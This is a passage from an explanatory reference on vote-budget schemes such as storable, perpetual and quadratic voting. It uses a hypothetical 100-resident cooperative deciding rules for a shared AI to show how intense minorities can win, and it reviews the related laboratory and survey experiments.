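Fixed periods are the easiest to explain, and they stop one year's mistakes from carrying over into the next. They also stop people from conceding a decision this year in return for more influence next year. Suppose everyone gets one bonus vote a year, and only repairs comes to a vote in the first year and only records in the second. The forty couldn't save their first bonus vote for records, and both sides could spend their second one there, so the majority would win by 120 votes to 80.

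Refills without expiry allow that kind of saving, but stocks of votes can become too large. Suppose ten residents have each saved nine bonus votes while the other ninety have spent all of theirs. The ten can cast 100 votes against 90 and win any decision they choose. In general, if each member of a group has *c* saved votes and everyone else has only a regular vote, the group needs more than 100/(2 + *c*) members to win. The same formula gave the threshold for a single bonus vote of weight *c*, so a large stock poses the same danger as a very heavy bonus vote.

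A cap of two saved votes would set that threshold at 25 members, which is the right figure for the residents' values on records. But people with a full balance lose the next refill unless they spend a vote, so some will spend one on things they barely care about.

Letting saved votes decay avoids the problems of full balances and deadlines. A saved vote that loses 20 percent of its weight at every decision poses the same problem as a series with a 20 percent chance of ending each time, so a person with one such vote should spend it at any intensity above 0.5. A loss of 10 percent raises the threshold to about 0.63, and a loss of 5 percent raises it to about 0.72. The designer can therefore control roughly how patient people are, even if nobody knows how long the series will last. The drawback is that residents will want their fractional balances explained. At a 20 percent loss, a resident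 who has saved everything for five decisions holds 3.36 votes.

None of these rules gives someone who is about to move out a reason to save, so that person will spend everything on decisions whose results they may never live with. A low cap or a short period limits the damage. For the cooperative, I would not allow unlimited savings in any form, since ten departing residents could then leave behind a rule that the other ninety oppose.

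### Charging only the winners

Macías (2024) proposes a different way to renew budgets, called pay-as-you-win storable votes. Everyone starts with the same number of votes and says how many they would put on each option. The option with the most votes wins. Only the votes on the winning option leave people's accounts, and the system divides them equally among all voters.

Suppose each of the cooperative's residents starts with 6 votes and casts as many on each decision as it is worth to them.

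| Decision | Majority's votes | Minority's votes | Winner | Majority member's new balance | Minority member's new balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repairs | 180 | 40 | Majority | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 2. Disputes | 120 | 80 | Majority | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 3. Records | 60 | 120 | Minority | 5.2 | 7.2 |

After the repairs vote, for example, the sixty together spend 180 votes and every resident gets 1.8 back. Total welfare reaches 420, and the number of votes in circulation stays at 600.

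People can still back long shots under this scheme because, as Macías explains in a forum post, *Storable Votes with a Pay as You Win mechanism*, they keep the votes they cast for an option that loses. A surprise proposal also does less harm, because people whose options have all lost so far still have all their votes.

The forty lost only the decisions they should have lost, but the scheme compensates people for losing whether or not the loss was efficient, so they end the year with more votes than the sixty. If the same three issues came back the next year, each of the forty could put 3.1 votes on disputes and win by 124 to 120, which would lower total welfare.

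Macías measures these two aims separately. One measure tracks how closely each side's victories match its political influence, and his scheme beat plain storable votes on it in every simulation. The other is an efficiency ratio on the same scale as the share of surplus. His scheme scored around 0.7, usually higher than plain storable votes. An earlier version, *Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism* (Macias, 2023), reported ratios between 0.7 and 1 when the minority made up more than 10 percent of the group. For smaller minorities the ratio was unstable and often low.

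The model behind the article has only two players, so it can't show what happens when people on the same side rely on each other to spend votes. A commenter on another copy of the post, *Storable Votes with a Pay as you win mechanism*, suggested that people would cast fewer votes than an option was worth to them if it looked likely to win. In the cooperative, the majority wins repairs by 140 votes, so any one of its sixty members could cast nothing, keep 3 votes and still get the repairs. If 47 of them did so, the proposal would fail by 40 votes to 39.

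Other commenters asked what happens when voters join or die. Macías replied that the scheme can redistribute a dead person's votes, and that new voters receive a share of the votes each winning side gives up. In the example, a resident who arrived with no votes and cast none would have about 4.2 by the end of the year. He was also open to charging for storage, which would work like decay.

### Weights that change automatically

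Under all these schemes, people have to decide when to save. Under perpetual voting, they only say which options they approve of, and the rule automatically gives more weight to people who have been losing. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, contrast this with storable votes, where a fair result depends on people saving and spending votes strategically.

One of their rules, Perpetual PAV, gives each person a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past decisions that went their way. In the cooperative, the majority wins the first decision by 60 to 40. Its members' weights then drop to one half, so the minority wins the second by 40 to 30. The minority's weights then drop to one half too, and the majority wins the third by 30 to 20. Over a long series, the minority wins about 40 percent of the decisions.

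But the rule doesn't account for which decisions people care about, so the same ballots can produce different results in a different order. If the disputes decision comes second, the forty win it and lose the records decision, and total welfare is 320, which is worse than under majority voting. If the records decision comes second, total welfare is 420, the highest possible.

Another rule, Perpetual Reset, adds 1 to a person's weight after every loss and returns it to 1 after a win. This guarantees that no voter goes 2*n* − 2 decisions in a row without a win, where *n* is the number of voters. With 100 residents, someone could still lose 197 times in a row, which would take almost ten years at 20 votes a year. The rule also overcompensates the forty, who would win every second decision if the two groups always disagreed.

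Lackner and Maly also want unanimous decisions to have no effect on later ones. Perpetual PAV does not meet this condition. If the cooperative first takes two decisions that everyone supports, every voter's weight falls to one third, and the majority then wins the first two contested decisions instead of only the first. Another rule, Perpetual Consensus, meets the condition, limits losing streaks and gives groups with fixed views their proportional share, but it is more complicated and harder to explain to voters.

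*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) extends the guarantees to groups that agree only some of the time. If 40 percent of voters agree on half of the decisions, about 20 percent of the outcomes should each be approved by at least one of them. A rule called Sequential Phragmén ensures this without information about future decisions. Stronger versions, which require a single member to approve of that many outcomes, are harder to achieve. The rules that Chandak and colleagues found for them need either the total number of decisions in advance or everyone's views on all of them.

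They tried the rules on answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. They trained one preference model per country and let the models vote on new dilemmas. When the countries' views differed enough, voting spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers.

Perpetual voting still leaves room for strategy. A majority member who is sure that repairs will pass can vote against them, count as a loser and keep full weight for the next decision. This is much the same as saving a vote, except that the member has to misstate their opinion.

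## When a minority wins and when it still loses

So far, the forty have won the records decision because the sixty cast their votes without considering what the forty would do. A majority that thinks ahead can stop them. Everyone knows that the forty care most about records, so the sixty can guess where the forty's bonus votes will go. If the sixty put their own bonus votes there too, they win records by 120 votes to 80 and still win repairs and disputes by 60 to 40. Total welfare falls back to 360, as under majority voting.

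The forty could then surprise the sixty by moving their bonus votes to disputes, which they would win by 80 to 60. If the sixty expected this, they would put their own bonus votes on disputes, and the forty could win on records again. Any fixed plan fails once the other side knows it, so the minority has to be unpredictable.

### Hiding and guarding

Game theorists call such contests Colonel Blotto games. Two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. The solution is usually a mixed strategy, in which each commander picks a plan at random with set odds.

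Suppose each group votes as a bloc and puts all its bonus votes on one decision. Each majority member loses 2 points if the minority wins disputes and 1 point if it wins records. The minority should therefore choose records two thirds of the time and disputes one third, so that the majority gains equally from defending either. The majority should defend records 60 percent of the time and disputes 40 percent. The minority then wins disputes 60 percent of the times it tries and records 40 percent, and either choice gives each minority member 1.2 points on average (0.6 × 2 or 0.4 × 3). The majority can leave repairs undefended because winning that decision would give each minority member only 1 point.

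With these odds, the minority wins 20 percent of the time on disputes and 27 percent of the time on records. Total welfare averages 368, which is higher than under majority voting but well below 420.

A more disciplined majority can guard two decisions at once. The minority can bring at most 80 votes to its target, so the majority is safe with 81, which takes 21 of its 60 bonus votes. The minority's best strategy is now to target repairs, disputes and records with probabilities of 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, and the majority's is to leave them exposed with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The majority exposes repairs most often because the minority has the least to gain there. The minority now wins a decision 27 percent of the time, and more than a third of those wins are on repairs, where it gains 40 points and the majority loses 180. Total welfare averages 349, slightly less than under majority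 voting.

So the full gain from 360 to 420 depends on the majority voting for its own priorities rather than trying to block the minority. Sixty neighbours may well vote that way, but an organised party that tells its members how to vote probably won't.

### Minorities without a commander

A bloc needs someone to pick which decision to target and tell the others. In their 2017 paper on polarized committees, Casella and colleagues study what happens when every voter decides alone. In their model, all decisions matter equally to everyone, and each voter has as many free votes as there are decisions.

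When the majority is large enough relative to the minority, they find an equilibrium in which majority members spread their votes evenly and each minority member puts all their votes on one decision, chosen at random. The cooperative just meets the conditions if each resident has three free votes. Each decision then gets 60 majority votes, so the minority wins a decision only if more than 20 of its forty members happen to pick it. On average, about 13 will. By the paper's formula, the minority would win 1.5 percent of decisions. If all forty instead agreed on one randomly chosen decision, they would always win it, by 120 votes to 60, provided the majority still spread its votes evenly.

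This problem is smaller in small committees. When two people face three over four decisions, the minority is predicted to win one quarter of the decisions if everyone acts alone and one third if each side coordinates. In laboratory experiments, students in the minority won about as often as predicted, although many players departed from the equilibrium strategies.

Casella and colleagues also prove that a minority can still win when its members make mistakes. A minority of *m* members facing a majority of *M* over *K* decisions always has some chance of winning if *mK* ≥ *M* and its members concentrate their votes enough and choose their targets at random. This holds even if the members concentrate to different degrees and the majority coordinates its best response. With a majority of ten, four decisions and a minority of six whose members each put all their votes on one decision, the minority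 wins between 14 and 21 percent of the time under the two majority responses that Casella and colleagues consider. But the theorem guarantees only that the chance is above zero, so the cooperative's 1.5 percent would satisfy it.

A large minority therefore has to agree on which decision to concentrate its votes on without the majority finding out. Three colleagues can do this privately, but ten thousand users of an AI service can't keep such a plan secret. If they rally publicly around their top priority, they can coordinate their votes, but the majority also learns where to concentrate its own.

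The majority may still leave a decision to the minority. Casella and colleagues find that all but very small committees have equilibria in which the two sides vote on different decisions. Nobody gains by switching, because no single voter can overturn a result. With four people against five and three decisions, the minority can win two. The researchers doubt that groups would often reach such an outcome, since it takes coordination both within and between the sides. But their voters have no priorities among the decisions, unlike the cooperative's residents. If each resident votes for what matters most to them, they reach such an equilibrium without planning.

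### When the other side's priorities are private

The majority can guard the right decision only if it knows what the minority wants most. *Minorities and Storable Votes*, the 2008 paper by Casella and colleagues that supplied the cooperative's values, also studies groups that lack this knowledge. A committee votes on a series of yes-or-no proposals, one at a time. Everyone knows that the minority favours all of them and the majority opposes all of them. But members learn how much a proposal matters to them only when it comes up, and they never see how much it matters to the other group. This intensity ranges from 0 to 1 and follows the same distribution in both groups. Each member has a regular vote for every proposal plus a stock of bonus votes, and everyone can see how many bonus votes the others have left.

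The paper compares two kinds of group. In a group with scattered priorities, members are on the same side, but how strongly each one feels is drawn separately. In a group with shared priorities, all members feel equally strongly about a given proposal, as in a disciplined party.

Given enough bonus votes, there is always an equilibrium in which a minority of two or more people sometimes wins, but there can also be equilibria in which it never does. For instance, if everyone else splits their bonus votes evenly, a single minority member who concentrates theirs may not be able to overcome the majority's lead. The paper rules out equilibria in which the minority never wins only when there are more proposals than majority members and bonus votes are plentiful. The cooperative would need more than 60 proposals and, if it had 120, more than 40 bonus votes per resident.

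Casella and colleagues make more exact predictions for a series of two proposals, where each person has two bonus votes, intensities are spread evenly and the number of voters is odd. With scattered priorities, everyone uses both bonus votes on the first proposal if their intensity is above one half, and otherwise saves them for the second. In a committee of three against two, the minority wins the first proposal if more minority members than majority members feel strongly about it. Its chance of winning is 3/16, or about 19 percent, for each proposal. A majority more than three times the size of the minority never loses.

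With shared priorities, the two minority members cast the maximum of 6 votes on the first proposal if they feel strongly about it, and only 2 otherwise. The majority casts 7 votes if it feels strongly and 5 if it doesn't. The minority therefore wins the first proposal when it feels strongly about it and the majority doesn't, and wins the second when the majority felt strongly about the first and the minority didn't. Each of these happens a quarter of the time. A minority with less than 40 percent of the members never wins, because the majority can outvote it on both proposals, so the cooperative's forty would be just large enough.

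| Predicted outcome | Scattered priorities, 3 against 2 | Scattered priorities, 5 against 4 | Shared priorities, 3 against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the minority wins | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| Proposals it should win to maximise total welfare | 22.5% | 28.5% | 33% |
| Minority member's payoff relative to a majority member's | 26% | 36% | 38.5% |
| Share of surplus, storable votes | 71% | 61% | 60% |
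| Share of surplus, majority voting | 75% | 62% | 53% |

In every column the minority wins somewhat less often than it should. Storable votes raise total welfare only when the group's members share priorities. When priorities are scattered, the minority's victories slightly lower total welfare in a small committee.

### What happened in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested these predictions with 167 students in eleven sessions at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. Ten sessions used groups of three against two, and one used five against four. A computer gave each student an intensity between 1 and 100 for the first proposal, and the student chose how many bonus votes to add. Any left over went to the second proposal. Students played this pair of votes 15 to 30 times, with new people each time but always on the same side. They earned money for every proposal that went their way. Minority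 members took home about 17 dollars on average and majority members about 31.

Three sessions tested scattered priorities, and the other eight tested shared ones. In three of those eight, the members of each group voted separately without talking. In another three, one student cast all of a group's votes. In the last two, group members could exchange messages before voting.

| Result | Scattered priorities, 3 against 2 | Scattered priorities, 5 against 4 | Shared priorities, 3 against 2 |
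|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the minority won | about 15% | about 23% | 22–26% |
| Minority member's payoff relative to a majority member's | 16–20% | 30% | 32–44% |

Every figure in this table would have been zero under majority voting. The frequency of minority victories differed from the prediction by 3 percentage points on average. The relative payoff differed by 5 points on average, usually because the minority earned a little less than it could have.

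Total welfare matched the theory less closely. Across the sessions with scattered priorities, the share of surplus was 10 points lower with storable votes than with majority voting, close to the predicted loss of 9. Across those with shared priorities, it was 2 points higher, short of the predicted 7. Much of the shortfall came from one UCLA session with group representatives, several of whom chose almost at random. A gain of 2 points is too small to recommend storable votes for welfare alone, but the minority in these sessions gained a good deal with little or no loss of total welfare.

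The students were far from perfect strategists. Only about half of them cast more votes on the proposals they valued more at least 90 percent of the time. Minority members played closer to the equilibrium than majority members did, and they had more to lose by departing from it. A minority member who always split the two bonus votes evenly would lose 15 percent of their expected payoff with scattered priorities and 50 percent with shared ones, compared with 4 and 8 percent for a majority member.

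### How many decisions a minority needs

The experiments covered minorities of at least 40 percent, but many of the groups that a shared AI could harm are much smaller. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, gives the number of decisions a budget must cover before a small minority can win even one.

Suppose both sides vote as blocs, ballots are secret and simultaneous, and the majority spreads its budget evenly over *K* decisions. The minority makes up a share *m* of the voters and puts its whole budget on one decision. If votes are freely storable at a uniform price and each person has *B* of them, the minority brings *mB* votes per head of the electorate to its target and the majority brings (1 − *m*)*B*/*K*. The minority wins if

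*K* > (1 − *m*)/*m*

Under quadratic voting with *B* credits each, a minority member buys √*B* votes on the target, and a majority member buys √(*B*/*K*) on every decision. The minority then wins if *m*√*B* is larger than (1 − *m*)√(*B*/*K*), which means that

*K* > ((1 − *m*)/*m*)²

A 20 percent minority therefore needs more than 4 decisions with freely storable votes and more than 16 under quadratic voting.

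| Minority's share of voters | Fewest decisions, freely storable votes | Fewest decisions, quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 17 |
| 10% | 10 | 82 |
| 5% | 20 | 362 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,802 |

Quadratic voting requires so many more because it lets the majority defend more decisions with the same budget. If twenty people put everything on one decision, the other eighty can match them by each casting a quarter as many votes there. When every vote uses the same amount of budget, this takes a quarter of each person's budget, so the eighty can match the twenty on four decisions. Under quadratic voting, the budget used grows with the square of the votes cast, so the same votes take a sixteenth of the budget and the eighty can match the twenty on sixteen decisions.

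The uniform-price figures agree with known results. In the Blotto game, a player with at least *n* times the opponent's resources can be sure of winning all *n* contests (Roberson and Kvasov 2010, *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*). Election lawyers use the same threshold for cumulative voting. Engstrom (2010), in *Cumulative and Limited Voting*, calls it the threshold of exclusion, the share of voters a group must exceed to elect a candidate however everyone else votes. It is 20 percent for four seats and 10 percent for nine (FairVote, *Victory Thresholds of Representation*).

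Past that threshold, a group electing representatives is sure of a seat. Its candidate only has to finish among the top four or the top nine, so the majority gains nothing from knowing whom the group supports. But a yes-or-no decision has only one winner, so a majority that knows which decision the minority is targeting can move its votes there. The table therefore gives a bound on what is possible, not a prediction of what will happen in equilibrium. A majority that spreads its votes evenly can't lose outright when there are fewer decisions than the table shows, and with that many or more, the minority can win but isn't guaranteed to.

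Suppose 100 voters each have five votes to divide freely among five decisions. A bloc of twenty can put 100 votes on one decision. The other eighty have 400 votes, enough to put 101 on three decisions but not on four. If the twenty choose their target at random and keep it secret, they win it at least 40 percent of the time. With seventeen decisions under quadratic voting, the majority can cast enough votes on fifteen to be sure of winning them, and the minority wins its target 12 percent of the time.

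A majority that neglects some decisions can lose to a much smaller group, as when ten residents with free votes won the records decision by 30 to 0. But if the majority spreads its bonus votes evenly, a single bonus vote of regular weight never lets a minority of a third or less win, however long the ballot. With three decisions on the ballot, even the forty could only tie, since the sixty could bring every decision up to 80 votes. The designer therefore faces a trade-off, because the bonus vote raises average welfare most on short ballots, while small minorities need long ballots and free votes.

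### Minorities that budgets protect badly

A 5 percent minority has the larger total stake only when each member cares more than 19 times as much as each of the others, so most of its defeats don't lower total welfare. Defeats are more troubling when a small group has one vital interest, and quadratic voting handles these cases badly. Suppose twenty people care about only one of ten decisions, while eighty care equally about all ten, and each person's values add up to 10. On that one decision, the twenty have 200 points at stake and the eighty have 80. If everyone has ten votes to spread freely across the decisions, the twenty can win by 200 votes to 80. With ten quadratic voting credits each instead, they lose by 80 to 63.

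Groups that care intensely about everything are even worse off. Suppose each of the forty relies on the AI for daily tasks and values every decision at 6, while each of the sixty values every decision at 2. The minority should win all three decisions, because each is worth 240 points to the minority and only 120 to the majority. But the forty have no less important decision from which to move votes. If everyone spreads their votes evenly, the forty lose all three, and total welfare is 360 out of a possible 720. If the forty secretly put all their votes on one decision, they may win it, which raises the total to 480.

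Casella and colleagues (2008) exclude this case by giving both groups the same distribution of intensities. They explain that using different distributions would mean taking a stance on which group cares more. A designer willing to take that stance, for example on behalf of disabled users, has to do it openly through larger budgets or special protections.

Disagreement within the minority can be just as damaging. If the forty oppose all three proposals but divide about equally over which is worst, they cast no more than 54 votes on any decision, while the majority casts at least 60 on each. To win the records decision, more than twenty of them must put their bonus votes there, even if no majority member does. That is hard to coordinate among people who have never met, such as patients with a rare illness who share a grievance about how an AI gives medical advice.

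Harms that cannot be undone are the hardest case. Suppose the records proposal came up every year and the forty had a 90 percent chance of blocking it each time. Its supporters would need to win only once, because after the AI had kept and shared what residents told it, no later vote could undo that. If each year's result were independent, the forty would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of blocking the proposal ten years in a row.

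Such a minority can't be unpredictable either. In the mixed strategies, the forty sometimes put their bonus votes on disputes, which leaves records undefended. People who can't accept losing records even once will defend it every time, and the majority will know this. The majority can then put its own bonus votes on records without risking any other decision, since the minority has none left to use elsewhere. A vote budget therefore gives the least protection to the people who most need to win one particular decision.

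Requiring a proposal to pass twice in a row, in ballots a year apart, would raise the chance of getting through ten years safely from 35 to 92 percent, assuming the same odds. The delay would also give people time to organise or leave. But it doesn't protect someone harmed by inaction, such as a blind resident who loses access while the cooperative waits to confirm a fix. It is safer to keep the most serious matters off the ballot. Casella and colleagues likewise want political remedies such as storable votes to supplement a judicial system that protects minority rights, not replace it.

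### Should a minority win when total welfare falls?

When the minority cares more, welfare and fairness are both reasons to let it win. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) found in simulations based on survey data that 85 to 95 percent of minority victories raised total welfare when the minority's preferences were particularly intense. When the groups care equally, as in the 2017 paper, welfare and fairness conflict because each minority victory lowers total welfare. Casella and colleagues still defend such victories as fair, using a measure of welfare that gives less weight to each further gain for people who already have a lot.

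The square root is a simple measure of this kind. Suppose all 100 residents value every decision at 2. The table shows the sum of their points and the sum of the square roots of their points.

| Decisions the minority wins | Total welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 147 |
| 1 | 320 | 177 |
| 2 | 280 | 165 |
| 3 | 240 | 98 |

The minority should never win if the goal is to maximize total welfare. Under the second measure, it should win one decision in three, close to its share of the residents. If the cooperative gives equality less weight by raising each person's points to the power of 0.8 instead of taking the square root, no victories and one victory score almost exactly the same. The designer has to choose how much weight to give equality, because the ballots don't determine it.

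Someone who accepts the fairness argument may still find a vote budget too unreliable. In the simple equilibria of the 2017 paper, the majority always wins at least one decision, and the minority can win none. The forty win at least one decision on 27 percent of ballots against the disciplined majority described earlier. With one such ballot a year, they would have a 38 percent chance of going three years without a win. Perpetual voting, with its automatic weights, limits such streaks better.

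Some countries guarantee minorities a share of power directly, as Lebanon does by reserving executive posts for particular groups. Casella and colleagues consider such provisions heavy-handed and hard to adapt as a society changes. Vote budgets don't require anyone to name the groups, which matters for an AI whose users divide differently from one question to the next.

This neutrality also means that a vote budget helps a minority whatever its goals are. In 2008, Casella and colleagues cited Madison, Mill and Tocqueville as sources of the view that a democracy is legitimate only if it shuts out no group "with socially acceptable goals". A vote budget can't test whether a group's goals are acceptable. If forty residents wanted the AI to report on their neighbours' visitors, they could concentrate their votes on that proposal and win, as they did on records. The list of matters kept off the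 ballot therefore has to protect residents from intense minorities as well as from majorities.

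## Laboratory and ballot experiments

Vote budgets help an intense minority only if people use their votes reasonably well. Someone who places a bonus vote at random shows nothing about what matters to them, and hardly anyone could work out the exact stakes at which to use a vote rather than save it. To find out how much this matters, researchers have paid students to play voting games in which a computer sets the stakes. They have also asked voters how they would use extra votes in contests they already had opinions on.

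### Wrong cut-points, good results

In an experiment published in 2006, Casella and colleagues tested storable votes with 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote for each proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Before each vote, the computer showed each student a random number between −100 and 100. Its sign determined which side the student was on, and its size determined how much the student would earn if that side won. Students didn't see anyone else's number, or their own number for the next proposal. In all but one session, students played 30 such series, each time in a new group, and they earned about 25 dollars an hour.

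The table shows the shares of surplus the students would achieve in theory. Again, tossing a coin on every decision that isn't unanimous scores zero.

| Group size | Proposals | Predicted share with storable votes | Predicted share with ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 52.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 80.4% or 82.6%, depending on the equilibrium | 85.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 80.7% | 85.7% |
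| 6 | 2 | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 86.1% | 80.8% |

Two people with ordinary votes score zero because each of their disagreements ends in a tie.

The students' results were very close to these predictions. Casella and colleagues compared each session's result with what the same students would have achieved by playing the equilibrium strategies with the numbers they drew. The predictions accounted for 97.5 percent of the variation between sessions, although the large difference in results between groups of two and larger groups makes a close fit easier to get. Compared with ordinary votes, storable votes raised the share of surplus by an average of 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six. They lowered it by 3 points in groups of three, where the theory also predicts a loss.

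Yet few students played the equilibrium strategies. They generally cast more votes when their numbers were higher, and in every session more than half could have followed that pattern perfectly by changing fewer than a tenth of their choices. But they added votes at the wrong points. In groups of two with two proposals, they should have saved both bonus votes when their number was below 50 and spent both when it was above. The median UCLA student added one bonus vote at 37 and the other at 62. In groups of six, the median cut-points were 30 and 65, while the equilibrium ones were 45 and 55. Students seem to have used much the same rule of thumb in groups of every size, and practice changed it only slightly.

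Students earned nearly what the theory predicts, partly because mistakes near a cut-point reduce earnings very little. A student who values the first of two proposals at 45 should save both bonus votes, because the second proposal will be worth 50 on average. Spending one anyway trades some influence over a decision worth 50 on average for the same influence over one worth 45. Spending one on a proposal worth 5 would be a much worse mistake, and students rarely made it.

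For groups of two, a short calculation shows how small the loss is. Suppose the other player uses the best strategy. Every bonus vote that a player casts on the first proposal then adds as much to the chance of winning there as it takes away from the chance of winning the second. If the player casts that vote whenever the intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above *c*, the average gain is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*). This is highest at 0.5 and falls slowly on either side. A player who adds one bonus vote above *a* and the other above *b* therefore gets the following share of the best possible gain over ordinary voting:

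2*a*(1 − *a*) + 2*b*(1 − *b*)

For the median UCLA student, with cut-points of 0.37 and 0.62, this comes to 94 percent.

Some of the mistakes also helped the group. If two players agreed to cast one vote for values below 33, two for values between 33 and 66, and three for values above 66, they would get 44 percent of the surplus instead of 37. Neither would have a selfish reason to keep the agreement, but the median students played close to it without any agreement. Against an opponent who played the average student's strategy, 25 of the 36 students in these sessions had cut-points that would earn more than the equilibrium payoff.

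When Casella and colleagues simulated students who chose their number of votes at random, earnings fell in every treatment. The students' actual choices were better explained by a model in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their earnings than by one in which they play the equilibrium strategy with occasional random slips. Voters therefore need to know which decisions matter more to them, but they don't need to calculate exact cut-points.

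That is encouraging for the cooperative, because any resident can follow the advice to save extra votes for what they care about most. However, the advice was easier to follow in the experiment, where students could read their intensity off a screen. Residents would have to work out how much a rule about records matters to them before they had lived under it. The series were also very short. With one bonus vote and ten decisions to come, a voter who uses it on the first decision with an intensity above 0.5 will use it at an average intensity of 0.75, when 0.86 was possible. That loses almost a third of the gain from saving. The students did adapt somewhat to the length of a series. Those with three bonus votes were less inclined to use most of them at once when there were three proposals instead of two.

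### Two sides that disagree about everything

In that experiment, a student's allies changed from one proposal to the next. *A simple mechanism for resolving conflict* (Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, 2010) instead studies two parties with opposed preferences that must settle several issues at the same time. As in qualitative voting, the parties have only free votes. Subjects again achieved almost the predicted welfare, even when their behaviour was far from equilibrium.

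Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer also observed that equilibrium play became more common and honest play less common as participants gained experience. Ballots may therefore become a less reliable record of what users care about as people learn to anticipate the other side, even if the votes still produce good decisions. This would matter to a designer who hoped to use the ballots to decide, for instance, what an AI's developers should work on next.

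*The role of information in different bargaining protocols* (2012), a follow-up written with Rosemarie Nagel, compared the vote budget with free negotiation. Negotiation did best when each party knew how much every issue was worth to the other, and the vote budget did best when they didn't know. In the cooperative, negotiation would probably not help the forty, because they have nothing to bargain with, even though everyone knows they care most about records.

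### The Columbia student elections

The value of a vote budget depends on how strongly voters feel about each decision, and in laboratory experiments researchers choose how strong those feelings are. In spring 2006, Casella and colleagues therefore attached a survey to student elections at Columbia University's School of General Studies and Columbia College. They studied the contests with only two candidates or party lists, three at General Studies and four at the College. Students rated how much they cared about each contest from 1 to 10 and said where they would cast one bonus vote. The actual elections used ordinary votes. Respondents were entered in a prize draw for iPods and gift certificates.

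The researchers had 276 usable responses from General Studies and 502 from the College. At General Studies, 89 percent of respondents said they would put the bonus vote on a contest they had scored highest, as did 81 percent at the College. Those who chose another contest often picked the most prominent one. Few seem to have looked for the closest race, and many would have struggled to find it. About half of the General Studies students who predicted the presidential contest named the wrong winner.

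The bonus votes would not have changed the winner of any contest among the respondents. They came closest to being useful in the College's contest for academic affairs representative. The winner's 230 supporters rated the contest 4.9 on average and the loser's 195 rated it 6.1, so the losing side had slightly more at stake in total. It also got more bonus votes, 38 against 30, but would still have lost by 260 votes to 233.

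These seven unchanged results are not separate tests, because a student who moves the bonus vote from one contest to another changes the margin in both. The ballots at each school together produce a single set of winners, so the survey contains two observations, one for each school. Surveying more students would have given a more accurate picture of each school's preferences, but it would not have added a third observation.

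Any group that tries a vote budget gathers evidence about it slowly. If the cooperative holds one ballot a year on three proposals, it gets one observation a year. Suppose a minority wins something in exactly two of the first ten years. The chance of that record is 28 percent if the true rate is 15 percent of years, and 23 percent if it is 30 percent. After a decade, the residents still could not tell which rate describes their scheme. Laboratories can avoid this problem by running small groups many times. The sessions at Caltech and UCLA produced 1,900 series, although the same students took part in many of them.

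### Ten thousand simulated elections

Casella and colleagues could not rerun the student elections, so they simulated them by bootstrapping. This is like writing each respondent's votes, scores and bonus vote on a slip of paper, then drawing slips from a hat, copying each one and putting it back before the next draw, until there are as many copies as there were respondents. Some students appear several times in the new electorate and others not at all. The researchers created 10,000 electorates this way for each school and counted the votes in each with and without the bonus vote.

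Because the survey answers were hypothetical, the researchers used four assumptions about where voters put their bonus votes. The table shows how often a minority won at least one contest.

| Where simulated voters put the bonus vote | General Studies | Columbia College |
|---|---|---|
| Where the student said they would | 16% | 11% |
| According to a statistical model of the students' answers | 14% | 15% |
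| On the contest with their highest score | 16% | 23% |
| The same, but never on the most lopsided contest | 15% | 29% |

Casella and colleagues report in summary that particularly intense minorities had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest. Between 85 and 95 percent of these victories raised total welfare. Both ranges describe the College, where the losing side in the academic affairs contest felt more strongly. The chance of a minority victory there was only 11 percent when simulated voters used their bonus votes as the students had said they would.

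At General Studies, the two sides felt about equally strongly in the close contests. A minority won at least one contest in about 15 percent of the simulated elections there under every assumption, but welfare rose in at most 72 percent of those cases. The average effect on welfare was slightly negative when the simulations used the students' own bonus-vote choices. The bonus vote reduced inequality between voters at the College in at least 90 percent of the cases where a minority won, but had no consistent effect on inequality at General Studies. This fits the theory, since a bonus vote has little to correct when both sides care about equally.

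The bonus vote also produced fewer minority victories than it should have. The minority in the academic affairs contest had the larger stake in 40 percent of the simulated College elections but won in only 9 to 28 percent of them, depending on the assumption.

The survey respondents were also more evenly divided than the whole College electorate, in which the academic affairs winner led by 1,060 votes to 634. If all 2,057 voters had cast bonus votes on that contest as often as the respondents did, it would have received about 280 bonus votes, too few to close the gap of 426 even if all of them had gone to the loser. Casella and colleagues don't claim to estimate what would have happened in the actual elections. Their results apply to an electorate that resembles the respondents, where the contest is much closer.

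### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez used the same method for questions of public policy, and tested quadratic voting as well. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about four proposals that campaigners were preparing for that November's state ballot:

- **Bilingual education:** allow bilingual classes in public schools again.
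- **Immigration:** make state law enforcement officials check immigration status after an infraction and report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities.
- **Teachers' tenure:** require five years of experience before tenure instead of two.
- **Public vote on bonds:** require voters' approval for public infrastructure projects of more than 2 billion dollars.

They chose these from a list of ten after a trial survey, partly because none looked like a landslide. Vote budgets are most likely to change results in such contests, so the study is weaker evidence about a ballot full of lopsided ones.

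Respondents first voted on each of four proposals and divided 100 points among them to show how much each mattered to them. About half then placed a single bonus vote, and the rest filled in a quadratic ballot. After the researchers removed unusable responses, the groups had 306 and 313 members. To give the votes some consequence, the researchers promised that if a proposal passed, they would donate 250 dollars to an organization working in favour of it.

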